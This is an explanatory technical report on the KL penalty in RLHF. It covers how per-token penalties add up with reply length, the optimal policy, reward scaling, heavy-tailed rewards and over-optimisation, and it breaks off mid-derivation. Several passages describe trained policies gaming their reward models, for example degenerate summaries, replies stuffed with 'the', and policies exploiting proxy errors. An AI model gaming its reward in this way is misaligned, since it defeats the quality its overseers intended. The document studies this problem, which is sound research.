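# The KL penalty in RLHF practice: per-token costs, response length and the choice of β

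## What the KL penalty is and why RLHF uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. During this training, the KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a fixed earlier version of itself. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and a coefficient written β sets the size of the penalty. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations use such a penalty as of 2026.

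### From tokens to a scored reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a GPT-2 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In autoregressive sampling, a routine draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the reply's log-probability is a sum with one term per token. In reinforcement learning, the model's distribution over replies is called its policy.

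*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the usual three stages. First, people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning, on about 13,000 prompts). Next, people rank several outputs for the same prompt, and the rankings are used to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a complete reply and outputs one number. It is trained so that the difference between two replies' scores is the log odds that a person prefers the first, so a lead of one point means a predicted preference of about 73%. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the supervised model so that its replies score higher. A frozen copy of the supervised model usually serves as the reference policy, and the penalty measures how far the model being trained has moved from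 it.

The last stage usually uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In RLHF, the current policy starts each round by writing a batch of replies, which the reward model scores. Another network, the value function, predicts from each partial reply how much reward is still to come. Comparing these predictions with the actual outcome gives each token an advantage, which is positive if the outcome was better than predicted. Several gradient steps then raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower that of the others. PPO clips the objective so that once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further that way brings no gain. The updated policy then writes the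 next batch.

The summarisation experiments in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) treated each token as a time step, but the reward model scored only the finished summary. The experiments used no discounting, so the score counted as much for the first token as for the last.

### KL divergence and its direction

For a given prompt, the divergence that RLHF penalises is

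KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where π is the policy in training, ρ is the reference policy and the sum runs over all possible replies. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. No one can sum over all possible replies, but the weights in the formula are the trained policy's own probabilities, so its own samples suffice for an estimate. The trainer takes the log-probability of each sampled reply under π, subtracts its log-probability under ρ, and averages.

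Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B. The reference policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, and training moves the policy to 50% each. When the policy produces B, the log-ratio is ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. When it produces A, the log-ratio is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. Each happens half the time, so the KL divergence is the average of the two, 0.51 nats. The divergence is never negative, even though the log-ratio for a single sample can be.

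Swapping the two policies changes the result. KL(ρ‖π) weights the cases by the reference policy's 90% and 10%, and comes to 0.37 nats. A policy that always answers A has dropped a reply the reference policy sometimes gives, yet its KL(π‖ρ) is only 0.11 nats. For a policy that always answers B, KL(π‖ρ) is 2.30 nats. KL(ρ‖π) is infinite for both policies, because each rules out a reply that the reference policy can produce. The RLHF direction, KL(π‖ρ), which Lambert calls the reverse KL, therefore penalises a policy lightly for abandoning old replies and heavily for favouring replies that the reference policy hardly ever gives.

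### The penalised reward

Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty into the reward itself. Instead of the reward model's score r, their policy maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Averaged over the policy's samples, the penalized reward is the expected reward-model score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so β is the number of reward units subtracted per nat of divergence. Its effect depends on the scale of the reward. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports rescaling the reward model so that its scores on the reference policy's replies had mean 0 and variance 1. On that scale, ten nats of divergence subtract one standard deviation of reward at β = 0.1, the setting for summaries of news articles, and 0.3 standard deviations at β = 0.03, the setting for Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores to a mean of zero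 on human-written summaries but don't report rescaling the variance, so the same β may allow different amounts of divergence in the two papers.

RLHF's KL penalty came from earlier work on generating music and molecules. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used reinforcement learning to make a recurrent network trained on melodies follow rules of music theory while retaining what it had learned from data. Earlier methods let reinforcement learning overwrite the pretrained model, which is harmless only if the reward captures everything that matters. *Sequence Tutor* kept a frozen copy of the model, ρ, and trained the policy π to maximise E[r]/c − KL(π‖ρ). Multiplying by c gives the RLHF objective, with c in place of β. The mathematics came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues a reward while staying close to a prior policy.

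Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the term:

- It acts as an entropy bonus, meaning that it favours a policy that spreads its probability over many replies.
- It keeps the policy's samples in the range where the reward model is valid. Their reward model at first learned from replies that the reference policy wrote, and its scores for very different text are extrapolation.
- It keeps the text coherent and on topic. This reason belongs to their style tasks, in which labelers judged only how positive or how vividly descriptive a continuation was.

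The penalty term −β log(π/ρ) is the sum of −β log π, which is an entropy bonus, and β log ρ, which rewards text that the reference policy finds likely. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to write text that a sentiment classifier would rate as positive, once with no penalty and once with only an entropy bonus. Both policies reached a mean score that corresponds to 99.97% positive, and both wrote gibberish. In the printed samples, the policy without the bonus repeats the same string of nonsense for every prompt, while the policy with the bonus varies its nonsense. The entropy bonus alone did not preserve language, so the pull towards the reference policy must be what preserves it.

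The KL penalty does not make the content good. In one RLHF run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still kept the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon produced only coherent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

Later papers give fewer reasons for the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two: it acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says only that the penalty mitigates over-optimisation of the reward model.

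### Over-optimisation

The reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, which is the quality people want. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately produced over-optimisation by training policies at a range of β values against an early version of their reward model and asking labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. For a Reddit post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the over-optimised policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continued with stock phrases that it also used for posts about an idle colleague and about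 old scars. That policy's KL divergence from its reference policy was 250 nats, which is over five nats per token for a summary of 48 tokens, the maximum the task allowed.

Simple noise in the proxy does not explain such a collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work through the case where the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise that happens to be positive, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it keeps rising. In their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Either the errors have a less benign distribution, or the policy is finding outputs where the proxy and the true reward diverge, which is the danger described in Ziegler's second reason.

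To measure the effect cheaply, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. The score rises at first, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines. Because the peak occurs at a specific divergence, it is natural to speak of a budget for drift from the initial policy.

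Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large the KL budget should be when the reward model has learned from M comparisons. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy K nats from a reference policy chosen independently of the rewards can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and minimizing over t gives a bound of σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is at most 13.3 nats, even at p = 1, so moving the policy further than that from the reference cannot raise the bound on true reward.

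Thirteen nats is not a working limit. Their experiments fit the predicted dependence on M well, but selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than picking the best of n samples for the same improvement. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds nats without increasing it.

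### Drift from the reference policy and drift from the last update

PPO also limits divergence, but from the previous iterate, the version of the policy that generated the current batch. The literature often gives this limit the same name as the RLHF penalty, and even the same letter. Schulman and colleagues describe a variant of PPO that subtracts β·KL(π_old‖π), where π_old is the previous iterate. This β does not involve a reference policy, and the two distributions are in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. The clipped variant has no KL term, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that clipping does not by itself impose a formal KL limit. Textbook language can add to the confusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the penalty towards the reference policy a "trust-region penalty", although a trust region, in the work that led to PPO, is a bound on a single update.

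Clipping limits how far each round moves the policy from its previous iterate, whereas the KL penalty measures its distance from a fixed reference policy. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, two million replies in batches of 1,024 made about 1,950 rounds, and the previous iterate changed in every round. Suppose the reference policy gives a token a probability of 1%, and each round multiplies that probability by 1.2, the upper limit of the usual clipping range. After 25 rounds, the probability is 95% and the log-ratio to the reference policy is 4.6 nats, even though every round stayed within the limit on step size.

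Drift from the initial policy can also grow faster than the number of updates. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so a hundred equal steps in one direction produce ten thousand times the divergence of one step. Gao and colleagues observed roughly this quadratic growth when they trained without a penalty, though they add that PPO's limit on each update does slow the drift if the implementation is well tuned. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves a bound on how far one on-policy update moves the policy, and calls it a "KL leash". That bound is measured from the policy just before the update, so it doesn't directly limit total drift from the initial policy.

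The distinction between drift from a fixed reference policy and drift from a more recent policy dates back to the penalty's introduction, when Jaques and colleagues contrasted their frozen prior with an earlier method that used the previous iteration's policy as its prior. It matters in practice again because, as Lambert reports in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents drop the reference penalty and limit drift from the sampling policy instead. This report covers drift from the fixed reference policy.

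How much of that drift the penalty permits is harder to determine than the formula suggests, because the penalty accumulates over the reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives the reward model's score at the end of the reply and a penalty of β times the log-ratio at each token. For their positive-sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the sequence KL, the total for a whole reply, at 10 nats on 24-token replies. The mean per-token KL was thus 0.42 nats, and the total penalty was 10β reward units. On a 2,400-token reply, the same sequence KL would average 0.004 nats per token, while the same per-token KL would add up to 1,000 nats. The practical question is how far the model may drift for a given β, response length T and code base.

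## How per-token penalties add up, and how much drift a fixed β allows

The KL penalty on a reply is a sum with one term per token, so the same β affects short and long replies differently. β also limits how far the best possible policy drifts from the reference policy over the whole reply.

### The chain rule

Because a reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so is its log-ratio between the trained policy π and the reference policy ρ:

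log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] = Σₜ log [π(yₜ|sₜ) / ρ(yₜ|sₜ)],

where yₜ is the token at position t and sₜ is the prompt together with all the tokens before that position. Averaging the left side over the trained policy's replies gives the sequence KL. On the right side, averaging over the next token at a given sₜ gives the KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at that point. The result is the chain rule:

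KL(π‖ρ) = E_π [ Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖ρ(·|sₜ)) ].

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states the rule for replies of random length, the usual case because a language model ends its own replies.

The partial replies sₜ in the formula come from the trained policy, so differences between the two policies add nothing to the sum if they appear only after openings that the trained policy never writes. No term in the sum is negative, so on average later tokens cannot reduce the total built up by earlier ones.

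In the earlier example, training moves the probabilities of replies A and B from 90% and 10% to 50% each, a KL divergence of 0.51 nats. If A and B differ in their first token and the trained policy continues each one exactly as the reference policy would, the whole 0.51 nats comes from the first token, whether the replies have ten tokens or ten thousand.

### Diffuse change and one-off change

Suppose β is 0.02 and training shifts the model's style by 0.01 nats per token. This is a small shift, equivalent to raising the probability of some class of words from 10% to about 14.5% at every position. Over 100 tokens, it adds up to 1 nat and a penalty of 0.02 reward units. Over 10,000 tokens, it adds up to 100 nats and a penalty of 2 reward units, which is two standard deviations of reward on the scale that Ziegler and colleagues used.

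Now suppose the policy instead makes a single change that adds 10 nats of KL divergence. It always opens with a phrase that the reference policy would use about once in 22,000 replies, then continues as the reference policy would. The penalty is 0.2 reward units whether the reply is 100 or 10,000 tokens long. The style shift incurs the same penalty at 1,000 tokens, but less in shorter replies and more in longer ones.

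Greater length therefore increases the total penalty for a change spread across the response, while the penalty for a one-off change stays small. A change with a small penalty can still be important, because a few tokens can determine whether a model refuses a request or which answer it commits to. A one-off change can also lead to a change throughout the response. If the policy writes its first sentence in French, the reference policy, given that sentence, will probably continue in French too, so the remaining tokens add little to the penalty.

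*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains a model to reason without labelled answers by rewarding agreement with the majority answer. Such a model might reach agreement by giving up reasoning. The paper proves that the KL from this collapse grows at least linearly with the length of the reasoning, provided that the collapsed model deviates systematically from the reference policy at a constant fraction of positions. The proof is sound, but the condition may not hold. After a few unusual tokens, the reference policy might itself continue in the collapsed style, which would confine the deviation to the opening.

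A summed penalty also creates an incentive for shorter responses. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which penalises divergence from a teacher model, points out that the sum equals the length times the mean, so a fixed β has an effective strength of β times the length and can favour shorter outputs. In the style example, cutting 1,000 tokens reduces the penalty by 0.2 reward units. This increases the total reward only if the shorter response scores nearly as well and stopping early is not improbable under the reference policy.

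### The optimal policy

For a given prompt, training tries to maximise the penalised reward

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖ρ).

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), both terms fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β E_π log [ π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator inside the logarithm is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to one. Their sum is Z = E_ρ[exp(r/β)], the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's replies. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

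π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the penalised reward becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum, and any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result from one identity and notes that researchers in statistical physics, control theory and language modelling found the formula largely independently.

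The optimal policy thus reweights the reference policy's replies by exp(r/β). At β = 0.02, a reward difference of 0.02 between two replies multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by 2.7, and a difference of one unit multiplies them by e^50, about 5 × 10^21. In the two-reply example, the optimum is 50/50 when B's reward exceeds A's by 2.2β, since the reference odds against B are 9 to 1 and e^2.2 is about 9.

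In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. J(π) differs from −β KL(π‖π*) only by a constant, so maximising the penalised reward means fitting the policy to that posterior, which is variational inference. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or on several if they tie, even when the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty is part of the goal, because a language model should represent a range of good replies.

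Their reading separates two ways training can fail. The target π* may be wrong because the reward scores replies inaccurately, or training may approximate a good target badly, perhaps because no setting of the network's weights can represent it. They acknowledge that this reading offers little help in choosing β. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a model of the data determines how much weight the evidence gets, whereas here the trainer sets that weight through β.

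They also don't explain why Bai and colleagues found that reward during RLHF rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. Part of the explanation may be that optimal policies trace a square-root curve as β decreases, if scores under the reference policy are normally distributed. With standard deviation σ, π* has a mean score σ²/β higher than the reference policy and a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats from it. The gain is therefore σ√(2KL), which is also the upper bound that Aouad and colleagues derive for true reward. An actual training run uses one β and passes through policies that are not optimal for any β, so this explains the finding only if the run stays close to the optimal policies.

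### A limit on the total, independent of length

The reference policy is itself one of the policies that training could choose. Its divergence from itself is zero, so its penalised reward is just its expected score, and the optimum must do at least as well:

E_π*[r] − β KL(π*‖ρ) ≥ E_ρ[r].

Rearranging gives

KL(π*‖ρ) ≤ (E_π*[r] − E_ρ[r]) / β.

The optimal policy's sequence KL is at most its gain in expected score divided by β. If β is 0.02 and the optimal policy gains 2 reward units, its KL is at most 100 nats.

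This limit on total KL does not depend on response length, so the mean KL allowed per token shrinks as 1/T. A hundred nats allow 1 nat per token on a 100-token reply and 0.01 nats per token on a 10,000-token reply. The style shift in the earlier example also averages 0.01 nats per token, so over 10,000 tokens it would incur a penalty of 2 reward units, which equals the entire gain. This assumes the gain is fixed. If longer replies leave more room to raise the score, the limit rises too.

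How loose is the limit? From the formula for π*, the log-ratio log(π*/ρ) equals r/β − log Z. Averaging this under π*, averaging it again under ρ and subtracting removes log Z and leaves

KL(π*‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π*) = (E_π*[r] − E_ρ[r]) / β,

which also follows from using Dymetman's identity in both directions. The slack is exactly the divergence in the opposite direction. In the two-reply example the gain is 0.88β, so the limit is 0.88 nats, of which the optimum uses 0.51 and the reverse divergence accounts for 0.37. With normally distributed scores the two divergences are equal, and the optimum uses half the limit.

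With a verifiable reward, one computed by a checker such as a test suite, the limit can be far looser. Suppose the checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy is right 10% of the time. At β = 0.001 the formula allows up to 900 nats. But with β this small, the optimal policy is practically the reference policy restricted to its correct replies, and its divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. More generally, if the top-scoring replies have total probability p under the reference policy, a policy can always give one of them with a divergence of only ln(1/p) nats, and further drift cannot raise the score. The optimal policy's divergence never exceeds that figure, however small β is. If a run drifts by 100 nats on such a problem, nearly all of the drift comes from changes that the reward did not require.

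All of this describes the exact optimum, π*, and training may stop long before it gets close. The inequality also holds for any other policy whose penalised reward is at least as high as the reference policy's, with that policy's own gain in place of the optimum's. A run that starts from the reference policy and improves its penalised reward at every step would therefore stay within the limit. The penalty removes the incentive to drift past the limit but does not prevent it. Steady improvement is not guaranteed with noisy gradients and limited batches, and a network that shares its weights across all prompts may drift too far on one prompt while improving the average.

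### Averaging the penalty instead of summing it

Some training code divides the KL term by the number of tokens and leaves the reward as it is. If every reply has T tokens, the objective becomes

E_π[r] − (β/T) KL(π‖ρ),

which is the original objective with β/T in place of β. The limit on the sequence KL is then T times larger, or T × gain/β. With β = 0.02 and a gain of 2 reward units, it rises from 100 nats to 10,000 nats at 100 tokens and to a million nats at 10,000 tokens. In both cases that is 100 nats per token. A policy choosing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary gives each one a log-probability of about −10.8, so an allowance of 100 nats per token hardly constrains anything. To restore the original limit on 10,000-token replies, the trainer would have to set β to 200.

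The costs in the worked example change as follows, in reward units at β = 0.02:

| Change | Penalty | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style shift of 0.01 nats per token | Summed | 0.02 | 2 |
| Style shift of 0.01 nats per token | Averaged | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| One switch of 10 nats | Summed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One switch of 10 nats | Averaged | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

Under averaging, the penalty for a diffuse change no longer depends on length, while the penalty for a one-off change shrinks as the reply grows. The ratio between the two penalties is the same under both rules, so the one-off change still has the relatively smaller penalty in a long reply.

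*Distill Where the Student Goes* recommends the mean because it makes β easier to tune across datasets. This is reasonable if the trainer cares about drift per token. But if the trainer wants to limit how improbable a whole reply may become, averaging removes that limit as replies get longer.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes three averaging operations that look alike in code but have different effects when reply lengths vary. Dividing the whole loss by the average token count divides it by a constant and changes nothing in expectation. Dividing each reply's loss by its own length gives replies different weights. Replacing the sum of log-ratios with their average changes the objective itself.

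If the penalty on each reply is β/T times its log-ratio, where T is the reply's length, then the optimal log-ratio is T(r − λ)/β − 1, where r is the reply's score and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. When two replies score above λ by the same amount and one is a hundred times longer, the longer reply's log-probability rises roughly a hundred times as much. The policy can reduce the penalty by adding tokens on which it agrees with the reference policy.

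### Reward scale and β

The formula for π* depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Multiplying both by the same number scales the whole objective but leaves the optimum unchanged. Adding a constant to every score also has no effect, because the constant cancels against Z. Published values of β may not be directly comparable, because papers can define it differently. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) defines β as the inverse of the coefficient used here, so a larger β there means a weaker penalty.

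Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, call the reward gap between a better and a worse reply, divided by β, the sharpness factor κ. If correct answers earn 1, incorrect answers earn 0 and β = 0.001, then κ is 1,000, and the target odds in favour of the correct reply are the reference odds multiplied by e^1000, a number with 435 digits.

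They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on mathematics problems at κ = 5,000, 2,000 and 200. The first two settings combined β = 0.001 with reward gaps of 5 and 2, and the third combined β = 0.005 with a gap of 1. Runs with a larger κ reached their plateau earlier, and those with a smaller κ finished with lower accuracy. Even at κ = 200, the idealised optimum puts almost all its probability on correct answers wherever the reference policy has any realistic chance of producing one. It therefore cannot explain these differences, so κ must have affected how training proceeded. No two runs reached the same κ with different reward gaps and β, so the experiment does not test whether widening the gap and lowering β are interchangeable in practice.

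Scaling the reward and changing β are not always interchangeable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several replies to a prompt and converts their rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The division cancels any change in reward scale, so if the penalty enters separately through the loss, multiplying every reward by five has no effect, but changing β still has its full effect. Jia and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without the division, so reward scale did matter in their runs.

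### One score at the end, a charge at every token

RLHF describes the same task in two ways. The reward model treats a whole reply as a single choice and gives it one score, while PPO treats each token as a separate decision with its own penalty. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch a contradiction in the classic method.

The two descriptions agree about the optimum if training uses no discounting. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) show this in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, using the chain rule to add up the undiscounted per-token penalties into the penalty on the whole reply. With a discount factor of 0.999, a score given after 10,000 tokens would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of its full value when training the first token, while the penalty on that token would count in full.

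Rafailov and colleagues also derive how the optimal policy distributes its drift. For every token before the last,

β log [π*(yₜ|sₜ) / ρ(yₜ|sₜ)] = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V(s) is the value of a partial reply, equal to β log E_ρ[exp(r/β)] over the reference policy's continuations of it. The optimal policy departs from the reference policy only at tokens that change the reply's prospects. With a correct-or-incorrect reward and a very small β, the optimal log-ratio at a token is the logarithm of the factor by which that token changes the reference policy's chance of success. A token that raises the chance from 10% to 40% has a log-ratio of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A token that makes no difference has a log-ratio of zero. Along a successful reply the log-ratios add up to ln 10, the 2.3 nats found above.

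In real training, the trainer has to find those decisive tokens from a single score. Brown and colleagues describe the score as a very sparse signal, and a value function has to estimate how to distribute it over the reply. The trainer can, however, compute the log-ratio at each sampled token directly. In a long reply, the policy is therefore trained with a precise penalty for each token but a poor estimate of what that token contributes to the score.

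An early token can lead the policy into text where it differs greatly from the reference policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the gradient of the sequence KL penalises each token for its own log-ratio and all later ones, so it discourages such early tokens. If the code instead differentiates the KL at each position separately, treating the partial replies as given, each token is penalised only for its own position. *On a few pitfalls* describes this as a popular way to minimise the sequence KL. It omits part of the gradient, and the omitted part covers more tokens as replies get longer.

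### Where the limit fails

The formula for π* requires Z, the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), to be finite. Z is always finite if the number of possible replies is finite or the reward has an upper bound. Otherwise the penalised reward may have no maximum. The gain can then grow without bound, so dividing it by β puts no limit on drift.

This can happen when reply length is unlimited. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, notes that Z may not exist unless reply length is bounded or the reward falls with length, and that some reward models' scores rise linearly with length. If the reference policy has a 1% chance of ending its reply at each token and β = 0.02, Z becomes infinite once the score rises by more than about 0.0002 reward units per token. A maximum length makes Z finite again, but the optimal policy then favours replies close to that maximum.

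Heavy tails cause a more general failure. A distribution of scores has a heavy tail if the probability of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential, and Z is then infinite for every β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case, for any score M and any positive ε, some policy has an expected score above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof moves a small amount of probability to very high scores. Moving probability c/t to scores above t raises the expected score by about c or more, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times log(1/q), where q is the original probability of a score above t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence falls towards zero as t increases.

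Suppose the probability of a score above t is t⁻³ for large t. Scores above one million then have probability 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference policy. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 replies raises the expected score by at least 10, and its divergence from the reference is about 0.0003 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty is six millionths of a reward unit. If the probability fell as e^(−t) instead, the divergence for the same change would be about 10 nats. Under a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, it would be about five million nats.

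The exponential case is borderline. Kwa and colleagues count it as light-tailed, and they prove that with light tails any fixed amount of KL allows only a bounded gain. But at β = 0.02, 10 nats of KL adds a penalty of only 0.2, so a policy that gains 10 reward units for those 10 nats still improves the objective. Z is finite only if β is above 1. Light tails therefore guarantee a finite optimum if β is large enough, but the β in use may be too small.

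The theorem also applies to language models, because generating text only appends tokens and the score depends only on the finished reply. Kwa and colleagues state this version for the KL averaged over positions, but their proof also bounds the summed KL, so switching from an averaged penalty to a summed one does not help.

The policy in the numerical case still writes 99,999 of every 100,000 replies as the reference policy would. If its extreme scores are entirely reward-model error, the proxy reward rises sharply while the true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, and the replies need not become harmful. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but they do not claim that training under a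 fixed penalty will find them. They think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow.

Researchers ran PPO on a language model with one billion parameters and added an artificial heavy-tailed error to the reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared. An adaptive controller adjusted β to keep the KL near a target. The model filled its replies with "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this.

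Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that weigh large probability ratios more heavily and include KL as the case of order 1. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain. In the numerical case above, the divergence of order 2 is about 18 nats, compared with 0.0003 for KL.

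They tested the idea by training a small language model against a proxy reward model whose scores they raised to powers of up to 10, which preserves the ranking of replies and stretches the extremes. A stronger reward model stood in for the true reward. Under the KL penalty, the true reward rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, it mostly rose and levelled off. But all runs used β = 1, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so the Rényi penalty was at least as strong for the same drift, which may explain some of the benefit.

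### Bounded and light-tailed rewards

Whether this matters in practice depends on the reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

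Sampling gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, yet a policy can make such events common with a KL divergence of about 10 nats. So they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores under the larger model. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the expected score by only 0.026. At β = 0.02, the penalty would be about ten times the gain. The search did not cover all sequences, and a light-tailed score does not strictly imply a light-tailed error, but both the sampling and the search results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these models. Zhang and colleagues also report that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They found heavier tails when they trained a policy to attack a reward model by feeding it raw token sequences without the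 prompt, which is not how RLHF normally works.

The theorem does not apply to bounded rewards, as Kwa and colleagues point out. If all scores lie within a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality implies that K nats of divergence can change the expected score by at most R√(K/2). The 0.0003 nats of the numerical case could then change it by at most about 1% of the range. Any real system has bounded scores, because its vocabulary and maximum length are finite, but the bound can be too large to help. The "the" experiment capped replies at 256 tokens, and scores still reached a billion. Getting a small enough bound usually means clipping or squashing the reward, which distorts the objective wherever extreme outcomes really are that good or bad.

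Light tails don't ensure that the true reward improves, either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero if it has no upper bound, it and the error are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. The independence assumption is the doubtful one. In their counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed, the error averages zero at every quality level, and only replies of middling quality have any error. Selecting for an ever higher proxy score then ends up selecting middling replies. They also use this kind of dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward decline.

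Dandapanthula and colleagues show how much damage a modest, bounded error in the proxy reward can do. In a simplified version of their example, the reference policy writes a bad reply once in a thousand, and the proxy rates bad replies slightly above good ones. A reviewer who checks 100 typical replies has about a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones, so the proxy looks accurate. At β = 0.02, if the proxy rates bad replies 0.14 reward units higher, they make up about half of the optimal policy's output. If it rates them half a unit higher, they make up nearly all of it. A policy that writes only bad replies has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference policy, so at β = 0.02 its penalty is 0.14 reward units, regardless of reply length.

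## Fixed β, hard limits and adaptive controllers

A trainer can control drift from the reference policy by fixing β, the penalty per nat of KL divergence, and accepting whatever drift results, or by fixing the amount of drift and letting β adjust. In theory, both approaches lead to the same set of policies, but they respond differently when the reward changes or when training stops short of the optimum.

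### Prices and limits

The penalty problem is the one from the previous section: maximise E_π[r] − β KL(π‖ρ). The constraint problem replaces the price with a limit of K nats:

maximise E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖ρ) ≤ K.

Every solution of the penalty problem also solves a constraint problem. If π* is the optimal policy for some β and its divergence from the reference policy is K nats, then π* has the highest expected reward of any policy within K nats of the reference. A policy with a higher expected reward and no more divergence would have a higher penalised reward than π*, which is impossible because π* is optimal.

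To go the other way, write the limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, β) = E_π[r] − β (KL(π‖ρ) − K), with β ≥ 0.

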